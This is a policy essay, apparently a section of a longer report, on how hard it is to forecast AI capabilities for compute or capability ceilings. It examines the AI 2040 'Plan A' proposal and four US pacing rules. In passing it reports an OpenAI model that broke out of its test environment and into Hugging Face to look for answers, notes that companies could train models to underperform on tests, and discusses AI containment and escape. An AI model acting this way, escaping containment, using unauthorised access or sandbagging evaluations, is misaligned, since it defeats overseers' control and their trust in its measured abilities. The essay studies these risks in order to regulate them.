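A ceiling would be set in terms of ability, so a forecaster has to convert predicted loss into ability, and this step fails more often than predicting loss does. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39%), scores improved smoothly enough as loss fell for a simple curve to predict them. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped late, varied too much to read, or showed no trend.

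Small changes in a test can also change the trend. On a set of common-sense questions, one research group found a clean curve, while another, which offered fewer answer choices, found scores that went up and down. Lourie and colleagues relied on data from two projects, one of which used models of no more than a billion parameters. They think better techniques may solve some of these problems. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that researchers had not tried the earlier methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming, which are closer to the abilities a ceiling would cover.

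Loss is a better guide to ability when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding that models trained on the same data to equal loss have similar abilities, even if their size and architecture differ. Under a compute limit, the training data would often differ between models.

Broad averages are easier to forecast than single skills. In a 2024 study, David Owen could predict models' total score on a collection of more than 200 tasks, but not their scores on individual tasks. This makes regulation harder because thresholds for specific dangers, which avoid many of the problems of a general human-level limit, are harder to forecast.

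### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In the paper's examples, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of compute and then rose sharply.

| Ability | Model | Training compute when it appeared (FLOP) |
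|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods | Gopher | 5 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last example also shows that experts can misread a failure. When GPT-3 did no better than chance, its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and about eight times the compute.

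Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all L tokens are right. If the errors are independent, the score is p^L. A steady rise in p then looks like a sudden new ability when answers are long.

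| Chance of getting each token right | Score on 1-token answers | On 5-token answers | On 20-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The evidence for this is strong. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers identified in one large collection appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, GPT-3's jumps disappeared. When they kept the strict rule but used many more test questions, even the small models scored slightly above zero.

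The scoring explanation doesn't settle the question, though. Wei and colleagues had already considered it. On six tasks, they found that the loss improved smoothly while the scores were still near chance, but this didn't indicate when the scores would rise. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, choosing metrics carefully removes some of the irregularity but not all.

The strict scoring rule is often the relevant one for a ceiling, since a cyberattack fails if any essential step goes wrong. A forecaster can predict the chance of success per step and convert it into the chance of completing the whole task, but the conversion magnifies errors. If the forecast is 95% per step, give or take two points, the chance of completing 20 steps ranges from 23% to 54%.

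Some of the remaining unpredictability seems to be luck. Training starts from random parameters, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models of the same size, trained on addition with different random starts, tended to either handle longer problems well or do badly on them. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in language models, using ten training runs at each of five sizes. On a simple repetition task, some of the smaller models never learned the skill, while all the models at the two largest sizes did, at different points in training. Each model that learned it did so abruptly, when parts of the network began attending to the right earlier tokens. Copying these attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump gave that version most of the skill.

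The models were tiny, with at most 410 million parameters, and the skills were very simple. A broad ability that draws on many such skills may well grow more smoothly.

### Forecasts from public models

Training a series of small models of increasing size is expensive, and outsiders can't do it for a company's private methods. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) instead uses about 100 public models. The method reduces their benchmark scores to a few underlying abilities and assumes that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and scores on simpler tests predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent. But a forecaster has to test some models from a new family first, which limits the method's use for a model built in a new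 way.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods by using older models to predict newer ones. The best method used a model's release date to estimate its general ability, then converted that estimate into a benchmark score, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. The worst method was off by about 20 points, and the best one that started from training compute was off by about 10 or 11. Release date probably worked better than training compute because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. If a ceiling holds compute fixed, the old relationship between release date and ability might no longer apply.

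Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, they expected 54% with simple scaffolding and 87% with the best available. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models on sale that month, scored about 77% with public scaffolds and 80.9% with its developer's scaffold. The 87% forecast was therefore about six points too high, and the 54% forecast was probably much too low, although the scaffolds differed. Their date forecasts were less precise, with a 95% range of August 2025 to May 2033 for when agents would match experts at AI research engineering.

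A ceiling also depends on the strongest model that a given amount of compute could produce, not the average one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the strongest model's performance from the best results that models with similar pre-training compute reach after post-training. This is closer to what a regulator needs, but the best achievable performance can change when someone finds a better post-training method.

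### Forecasting reinforcement learning

GPT-4's abilities came mainly from its first training run. Reasoning models also depend on reinforcement learning, for which forecasts reach much less far. In a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

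R is the share of problems solved, R₀ is its starting value, A is the level where it flattens out, C_mid is the compute needed for half the gain, and B sets how steeply R rises. The curve accurately predicted one run's result at 100,000 GPU-hours from the first 50,000.

That is a factor of two, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 for GPT-4. Developers increase compute by far more than a factor of two between models. For example, OpenAI used over ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1. The value of A also depends on the method. In one case, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked best in short runs fell behind in long ones.

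A close fit to past results doesn't show which curve to extend. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both this S-curve and a straight line, with compute on a logarithmic scale, to the first 200 steps of two training runs. Both curves fitted almost perfectly. They then continued the runs to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off.

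Suppose a model's score started at 40%, will level off at 80% and is now 60%, with B equal to 1. Doubling the compute would raise the score to 66.7% on the S-curve and 66.9% on the straight line, a difference too small for any ordinary test to detect. With ten times the compute, the two would diverge, reaching 76% on the S-curve and 83% on the straight line.

Cheng and colleagues found their forecasts reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning. Effects on untrained skills were even harder to predict, because the same mathematics training had opposite effects on two base models in many other tasks. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) reports that separate runs from the same base model tend to improve on the same problems, and that earlier trained versions of that model best predict which ones. Developers can't use this method on a new base model because it has no earlier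 trained versions.

### The margin for error

Because forecasts are uncertain, a developer has to aim below the limit. Suppose the limit is a time horizon of 40 hours, and errors in forecasts of the horizon's base-10 logarithm are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. To have a 95% chance of staying under the limit, the developer needs a margin of 1.645 standard deviations, which is 1.645 × 0.3 = 0.49 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 3.1. It may therefore start only runs with a predicted horizon of at most 40 / 3.1, or about 13 hours.

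| Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Highest forecast allowed, 95% sure | Highest forecast allowed, 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27 hours | 23 hours |
| 0.2 | 19 hours | 14 hours |
| 0.3 | 13 hours | 8 hours |
| 0.5 | 6 hours | 3 hours |

A factor of 3.1 is about six months of progress if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

The margin also has to grow with the number of developers. If 20 companies each start a run at the 13-hour line and their forecast errors are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds the limit is 64%. Keeping that chance to 5% would mean lowering the line to about 6 hours. In practice the errors would probably be related, since a new technique that spreads through the industry would make every forecast too low.

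A standard deviation of 0.3 may be too low. METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.28 orders of magnitude, and that was the uncertainty in measuring a model that already existed. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that METR excludes models with horizons above 16 hours when fitting its trend, so a forecast near 40 hours would extrapolate beyond the data used for the fit.

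There are also few data connecting compute to the time horizon. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found only seven systems with both a compute estimate and a METR horizon. METR has also revised its test suite, which makes forecasting harder. A tenfold difference on the original scale became about a 16-fold difference on the revised one, so forecasters would have to state which version they used.

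### Models that came out stronger than the trend

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was well above the earlier trend. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic made more than eight months' normal progress in two. Being six months ahead of the trend would use up the whole margin in the 40-hour example. Anthropic's own analysis found that recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before. The model also completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, so *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* infers that its 50% horizon probably exceeded 40 hours.

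It is less clear how exceptional the jump was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. The next model in the family, Mythos 5, brought no comparable surprise in AI research, where Anthropic described its abilities as on the "expected trendline of improvement".

These comparisons use past trends, which may differ from what a developer privately expected. In 2023, OpenAI planned to register forecasts for more abilities before large training runs and hoped this would become a common goal. A regulator could require developers to register such forecasts. After a few years, the record would show how large the errors are and whether some developers habitually forecast too low.

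### Testing during training

A developer could pause training at intervals, test the unfinished model, and continue only if the next stage looked safe. Each forecast would then cover a short step instead of the whole training run, and the developer could discover that a model was unexpectedly strong before training ended.

The benefit depends on how accurate the tests are. Suppose the horizon normally grows by 20% between tests, and one-step forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.1 orders of magnitude. With perfect tests, the developer could start another stage as long as the current horizon was below 40 / (1.2 × 1.46), or about 23 hours. If test error has a standard deviation of 0.28 orders of magnitude, the combined standard deviation is √(0.1² + 0.28²), or about 0.3, and the developer would have to stop at about 11 hours. A 20% rise would then bring the horizon to 13 hours, the same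 as with a single forecast before training. More frequent tests wouldn't help much if the same unrepresentative tasks caused the error each time.

Tests also take time. If each took METR's usual one to two weeks, ten pauses would leave the chips idle for 10 to 20 weeks, unless training continued during testing. Quicker checks are possible. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while staff ran about 12 lightweight assessments. These mainly covered alignment, and 24 hours is too short to time an agent on many week-long tasks.

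A sudden gain could still happen between two tests. In experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, skills appeared between saved versions only 1,000 steps apart, less than 1% of the 143,000-step training run.

The larger gap is that an unfinished model hasn't had post-training, so it may do badly as an agent only because it hasn't yet been trained to act as one. Testers could first give each saved version a short course of reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tried this on early versions of a model and found that the more problems a version could solve within several attempts, the better it did after reinforcement learning. Counting the problems a version solves within several attempts could therefore give an early estimate that takes little compute, at least in subjects where a program can check the answers.

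Even so, the estimate would cover only the post-training that testers tried. A developer might later use ten times as much, and customers might add better scaffolding or bring out abilities that the tests missed. The stopping point would need a margin for these gains as well as for forecast error. Stopping also leaves a partly trained model in storage, and anyone who has the parameters can resume the run. A rule that relied on early stopping would have to control those saved versions as strictly as finished models.

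## AI 2040 Plan A: a limit that rises to top-expert level

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, the fullest proposal yet for stopping AI near human level. *AI 2040* describes, year by year, how the United States and China put off superintelligence until 2040. The group offers this strategy, which it calls Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. The two countries start with a low shared ceiling on AI capability and raise it together until the mid-2030s, when they pause at "top-expert-dominating AI", which outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The pause lasts until researchers have solved alignment.

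### Setting the ceiling

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, explains how the two countries get there. With details that Kokotajlo and others have added, the main steps are:

1. The United States and China trace the world's AI chips, which the group thinks they can do for about 98.5% of them, and move them into data centres that both sides inspect.
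2. Training stops while they install the inspection equipment, around 2030.
3. Companies start training again and publish their research. The two governments raise the permitted level of capability at the same rate and at the same time.
4. In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising it, and huge numbers of AIs work on alignment.
5. Around 2040, if that work has succeeded, governments hand some powers to AI. If it hasn't, the pause continues with no set end.

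The level of the pause depends on a judgement about control, meaning the ability to prevent AIs from doing serious harm even if they want to. In the comments on the announcement, a critic doubted that people could stay in charge through ten years of human-level AI. An apparent AI Futures Project author replied that they expect control to work up to about the level of top human experts, and that if it fails sooner, the pause should come at "whichever level is low enough that control works".

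On this reasoning, "top expert" is a forecast of where control will start to fail, and the limit should move if the forecast is wrong. Alexander describes how researchers might check it. They would deliberately create misaligned AIs under tight containment, measure how well they can hack computers and manipulate people, and make sure these abilities aren't enough to escape the data centres. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying out a model's parameters would take decades. Strictly, then, the limit depends on the containment as well as the AI, and stronger containment would allow a more capable AI.

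This avoids some of the problem of uneven abilities, because skill at chess or chemistry matters little to a test of whether an AI can escape. But someone still has to judge which abilities count, how wide the safety margin should be, and what happens when American reviewers accept a safety case that Chinese reviewers reject. One commenter noted that the plan aims for 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of the computing power, and asked for equally exact figures on how reliably models refuse dangerous requests.

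An incident at OpenAI already provides some evidence about control at lower capability levels. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July, Kokotajlo discusses an OpenAI model that used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment during a difficult hacking test. It then broke into another company, Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers. The incident shows that a developer can be wrong about whether its containment works, but not that control will fail in Plan A's data centres, which are much more secure than OpenAI's test environment was.

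Another commenter gave a hypothetical example of how the limit might rise without anyone deciding to raise it. An Indian company publishes a way to make its AI more pleasant to use. Academics feel that the model has also become smarter, although its benchmark scores haven't changed. The American regulator's 200 staff are busy with complaints about bias and a data centre that harms fish. By the time they have talked to their Indian counterparts, European and American companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over a vague impression. Each step is ordinary, and the scenario depends on benchmarks missing something that users notice.

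Plan A's partial defence is that it is designed so that most progress during the deal comes from more computing power. Algorithms would improve slowly, partly because companies that must publish their methods have less reason to invest in new ones. If this worked, compute would be a steadier guide to ability. A fixed amount of training compute becomes 243 times as effective after five years if efficiency triples each year, but only 2.5 times as effective if it rises by 20% a year, an error that a regulator could correct for. But publication alone may not slow research enough, so regulators would have to restrict some of it directly. According to a commenter quoting a podcast, one member of the group behind the plan accepts this and expects most of the slowdown to come from regulation.

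The ceiling might also come too late. In the scenario, AI companies still haven't automated coding in 2028, and the deal takes effect around 2030. But Kokotajlo's own median estimate in July was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If that is right, the strongest systems could be near or above the planned ceiling before the two governments can enforce it.

### Four ways to slow development in one country

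Agreement with China may take years, so in August the AI Futures Project proposed rules that the United States could adopt alone. It was responding to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies. The employees asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The group takes controlling the pace to mean influencing when AIs above a specified capability level appear, and it suggests four options.

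| Option | Rule | What auditors measure |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | Companies stop improving their leading models, for example by using all their compute to serve outside customers | How companies use their compute |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% of compute serves outside customers and 25% goes to published safety research | How companies use their compute, and how capable their models are |
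| Older models only | Companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months ago, or that fall below a capability score | Training dates or scores, and what each model is doing |
| Risk limit | A company's work carries less than a set existential risk, such as 1% a month | Outside assessors' estimates |

The group would start with the simplest option and move to better but harder ones, choosing either the minimum shares or the rule about older models.

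A full pause is the easiest to check, because any training violates it. Companies could still generate training data to use once the pause ends. They could also keep making existing models cheaper to run, which would give customers longer reasoning and more attempts for the same money, so the ability available to them would keep rising.

The minimum shares leave 5% of a company's compute for making models more capable. AI 2040 Plan A assumes that safety research would contribute as much to capability as another 5%, so capability would advance as if about a tenth of the company's compute were devoted to it. A company could cheat by paying a customer to generate training data and buying it back, or by training on its records of customers' conversations. The rules would forbid both, and auditors with the same access as a trusted employee would look for violations.

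Much research improves both safety and capability, so an outsider would struggle to classify a project as one or the other. Requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research is a clever way to avoid this problem. A company that presented capability research as safety research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies may keep their best methods out of their safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. AI 2040 Plan A suggests starting at about 5% and raising the share once the arrangement works.

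Limiting research to a fixed share of a company's compute doesn't hold capability at a fixed level, because total compute grows. Suppose a company now spends half its compute on research, and the rule cuts this to a tenth. If its total compute doubles every seven months, the rate that 80,000 Hours cites from Epoch AI for global AI computing capacity, its research compute will return to its original amount in about 16 months. The group would therefore adjust the shares according to measured capability, perhaps using the Epoch Capabilities Index or a version weighted towards AI research. Companies could train their models to do badly on the tests. Auditors could respond by training the models further on research tasks and checking the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

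The rule about older models has a bigger effect when progress is fast. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a nine-month-old model has a little under a fifth of the newest model's horizon. If they doubled every 1.8 months, it would have about a thirtieth. The group likes this because a sceptic who expects slow progress would lose little by agreeing to the rule. The rule also means that the public would usually get a model before the company could use it for research.

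A training date is much harder to dispute than a capability score, but the rule would need to specify whether fine-tuning a model changes its date. Otherwise a company could keep fine-tuning an old model to improve it. It could also give that model better scaffolding or more computing time per task. Auditors would have to decide which activities count as AI research, and any exemption for safety work would give companies a reason to relabel other projects as safety work. Using a capability score instead of a date would directly limit the capability of models used for research, but companies could still train and sell stronger ones.

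The group considers the risk limit the best option in theory. A company with better safeguards could build more capable models, and one that caught a model misbehaving would have a reason to withdraw it. The group bases the 1% figure on the supposition that full-speed development would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies, that risk comes to roughly 1% a month for each.

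However, the risk allowed by a monthly limit accumulates. If the risks are independent, three companies at 1% a month reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months and 97% in ten years. A limit meant for a short race would therefore be far too loose for a long pause. To keep the total to 15% over ten years, each company would have to stay below about 0.05% a month, and nobody can estimate AI risk that precisely.

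The assessors are also open to pressure. Suppose four of them estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 4%. The average is 1.4%, which is over the limit. If the company persuades the most worried assessor to say 2%, the average falls to 0.9% and the company may continue, although its models have not changed. The group acknowledges this weakness and adds that a hostile government could use such judgements to punish a company it disliked. A rule about compute, by contrast, would apply equally to every company.

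For all these options, the group is confident that strict pacing should begin by roughly the time AI becomes an "Automated Coder". It describes this milestone both as full automation of coding and as the point where companies would rather lose all their software engineers than give up AI. These could be quite different moments, because a company might prefer AI to its engineers once AI alone outperforms engineers without AI, even if the engineers would still add a great deal to the AI's work. The second description would start the rules earlier, but it depends on a choice that no company actually has to make.

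### What the top-expert level would allow

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Top-expert-dominating AI also beats top experts at virtually all such tasks, so what Plan A allows differs from what it forbids largely in the word "much". Descriptions of the permitted level also vary. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours to imagine an AI "exactly as good as a top human expert at basically every profession", which is a lower standard than dominating those experts.

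A regulator could try to define "much" numerically. For example, judges could compare the AI's work with an expert's without knowing which was which, and the limit could be that they prefer the AI's work no more than 80% of the time. But the judges would be people assessing work better than their own. They might also prefer the AI's work almost every time long before the AI became superintelligent, and the test would then no longer detect improvement.

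The words "virtually all" create the same problem as any rule that waits for an AI's weakest skills to catch up, because its strongest skills will by then be far ahead of the experts. If the governments waited for an AI to meet the full definition before pausing, they could permit a system that was superhuman at hacking and AI research because it still lagged at something harmless. The test of control is a better guide to when to pause than the name of the level.

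The limit on each AI's ability also would not limit the total amount of thinking AIs do, which depends on their speed and number. Kokotajlo imagines a billion AIs thinking at 100 times human speed, which would do 100 billion years of thinking in one calendar year. According to 80,000 Hours, their population would double once or twice a year. At that rate, it would grow between 32-fold and about 1,000-fold over a five-year pause. The plan separately limits economic growth to one doubling a year through tradable compute permits.

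In the scenario's default course, where there is no deal, only two months separate top-expert-dominating AI from superintelligence. Suppose inspectors test a company's best model once a month and each test takes two weeks. A model that reached the top-expert level just after one test began could go undetected for about six weeks, or three-quarters of those two months. Under Plan A, limits on automated research should make this gap considerably longer, but it would shrink again if someone broke the rules, which is when inspectors would most need time. Current tests are nowhere near accurate enough to enforce a limit this close to superintelligence, so the pause would have to begin well before anyone was sure that AI had reached the top-expert level.

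### Whether to stop sooner

The group would let the limit rise this far mainly because it wants the AIs' help with alignment research. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, but a billion honest AIs at the level of human researchers might do it in a few years. Alexander adds that a long halt at a lower level might not last. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of surviving ten years and an 8% chance of surviving fifty.

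Cheating also gets easier over time. Alexander reports that the group estimates a country that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving, until a dangerous AI might need only as much computing power as a university has. The group also doesn't want to give up the benefits of AI. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We’re not exactly de-growthers".

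Dickens argues that stopping at human level would be harder than stopping now. AI that can do most jobs would be very valuable, so companies would lobby against a pause. It would also make secret AI research easier, since one person with a strong model might replace a team of specialists. Developers would have to weigh a certain loss of profit against a possible catastrophe, and Dickens doesn't trust them to judge this fairly. By then, AI might have changed society so much that today's plans would no longer work.

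Plan A addresses part of this because it imposes controls before AI reaches human level. Inspectors would already be in the data centres when the ceiling reached that level, which would make secret research harder. The temptation to continue would remain, and might be stronger than Dickens supposes. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Everyone else depends on a dividend from the AI economy. Dickens concedes that public anger over lost jobs could make a pause easier, but a generous dividend might reduce that anger.

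MIRI's draft treaty would set the limit much lower, before AI can automate AI research, because nobody knows where the danger begins. Plan A would approach that point in small steps and rely on researchers to recognise it. The two proposals therefore differ on whether control can be measured reliably enough to guide such an approach, and on how long a treaty can last. In the discussion of the plan, a Plan A co-author called a full shutdown a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

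A higher limit would also leave developers closer to superintelligence if the agreement collapsed. They would still have most of the work to do after a halt at the 2025 level, but could be two months away after a pause at top-expert level, with more chips than before. AI 2040 Plan A proposes destroying the chips built since the deal if it collapses. To make this credible, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily reach them. But the research published in the meantime would still exist, and so might copies of the models. One commenter proposed dismantling the factories that make advanced chips instead, and estimated that rebuilding them and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years.

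Stopping now would also sacrifice less than it first seems. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI progress halted today, existing models would change the world over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did. In August, some of his colleagues thought that starting strict pacing immediately would clearly be good, while others expected it to be neutral or slightly good. All of them wanted to try a moderate version right away.

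The case for using AI labour supports a limit high enough for AIs to do useful alignment research, which could be well below the level of the best human experts in every field. A billion AIs with the skills of competent researchers might make fast progress on experiments and on checking each other's work, but they might still lack the rare insight that the problem needs. In that case, raising the limit to top-expert level would help a lot. Nobody has evidence yet on how much alignment research would gain from that increase, and control is most likely to fail in that upper range.
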